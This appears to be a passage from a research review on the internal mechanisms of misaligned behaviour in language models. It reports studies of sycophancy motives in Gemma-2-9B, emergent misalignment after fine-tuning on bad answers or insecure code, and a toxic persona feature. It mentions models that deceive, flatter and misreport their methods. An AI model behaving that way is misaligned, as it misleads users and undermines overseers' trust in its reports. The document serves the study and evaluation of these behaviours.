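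Nearly independent directions can affect the same behaviour, so the number of directions is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy using directions created for other purposes, which represent roles such as a sceptic. Aamir and Bin Adil report that directions expressing doubt or scrutiny can achieve 68% to 98% of the reduction from a purpose-built direction, although the two kinds barely overlap.

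### Three motives for agreeing

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) asked whether one outward behaviour can have several internal forms. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations that put social pressure on it, and instructed it to play someone who agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A language model that read only the answers picked the correct condition from five options 57.8% of the time. For conflict avoidance it was right only 18.7% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. But Gemma's internal activations separated the three forms perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

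That perfect separation is weak evidence, because different instructions will produce different activations in a model. Jain and colleagues therefore also used situations designed to encourage each form without instructing the model to play a role, and could still tell the activations apart 96.7% of the time. They acknowledge that this result may reflect regularities in the wording of the situations.

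Other results from the same study suggest a largely shared mechanism. The three forms have a strong common direction and use many of the same attention heads. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for the other two forms, but none was specific to either of the other two. Removing the main directions for any one form had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer. Jain and colleagues did not test whether steering can turn one form into another, so the evidence fits one mechanism with variations about as well as it fits three.

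The answers here were so hard to tell apart that an evaluator would have struggled even to make a table of joint frequencies. By contrast, in the 37-model study of evaluation awareness, weak correlations between measures were an early sign that one label covered several traits.

### Eight behaviours after the same fine-tuning

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. Before and after, they measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and abusive content, and left out test questions on subjects that appeared in the training data. They express each change as a fraction of the room the behaviour had to increase:

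shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 80% is therefore a shift of 0.5.

At first sight, the results strongly favour one shared cause. A single component explains 77.5% of the variance in the shifts. The effective number of dimensions, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each component's share of the variance, is 1.63. It would be 1 if all the behaviours moved together and 8 if they were uncorrelated and varied equally.

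However, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before this analysis, so the remaining variation comes from differences in how the eight models responded to the same data. The average shift ranges from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. If fine-tuning affects some models more strongly than others, all eight behaviours will rise and fall together even with separate mechanisms. The researchers suggest that their fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it left much of the model's unusual architecture untouched.

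Most studies of emergent misalignment report one rate, often based on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used. That rate tracks the average shift well but doesn't show differences between behaviours. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the median gap on whichever behaviour differed most was 0.28, compared with about 0.07 from variation in the test items alone. On average, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A single hidden cause could still exist within each model, since its effects might differ between models, but the overall rate can't establish that it does.

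### Does lost capability explain the shifts?

Four of the eight behaviours (hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination) are measured by comparing the model's answer with a reference, so a model that had only forgotten facts could seem more misaligned. Domingues and colleagues first checked whether the models that lost more capability also shifted more. The correlations were in the direction expected if lost capability caused the shift, but they were weak, ranging from −0.04 for discrimination to −0.27 for hallucination.

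As a second check, they intervened on the training data. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they trained another copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones.

| | Trained on bad answers | Trained on good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in the four behaviours | 0.261 | −0.023 |
| Average change in capability | −1.36 points | +0.14 points |

The correlations are weak, so a 1.5-point difference in capability is far too small to explain a gap of 0.28 in the shifts. The content of the bad answers must explain most of that gap. The averages may hide exceptions such as Ministral-3-14B, which lost 6.7 points of capability and had the largest shift, so part of its apparent misalignment could be lost ability. The researchers also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and another run might give somewhat different results.

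Capability fell slightly as harmful behaviour rose, which on its own might suggest that damage to the model caused both. The matched training runs make that explanation unlikely, but they don't show how many internal mechanisms the bad answers changed.

### From fine-tuned models to ordinary ones

There is good evidence that fine-tuning often strengthens an existing mechanism rather than building a new one. The toxic persona feature came from a dictionary learned on GPT-4o's original training text, and steering with it worked before any harmful fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

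Even so, a mechanism can exist in an unmodified model without causing the mistakes that model usually makes. The toxic persona feature might be almost inactive on the prompts where the model both solves a task and misreports its method. To find out, an evaluator would have to record the feature's activity on those prompts, check whether that activity screens off the two behaviours from each other, and then reduce it. The experiments on emergent misalignment instead test what changes when training makes a model broadly harmful. They also mostly compare one harmful tendency with another, whereas the evaluator wants to know what links a tendency to a capability.

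Apart from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the experiments on internal mechanisms mainly used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility among models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the two newest models shifted least. These results give no simple rule for predicting what a much larger model would do.

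The misalignment that remains after an intervention is also hard to interpret. Replacing five heads left more than half of the medical model's misaligned answers and about a quarter of those from the other two models. Other heads might have the same effect as the five, or a separate mechanism might produce the remaining answers. The proportionality test from the last section would help here. If deception remained after the replacement while abusive answers disappeared, at least part of the deception would have another source.
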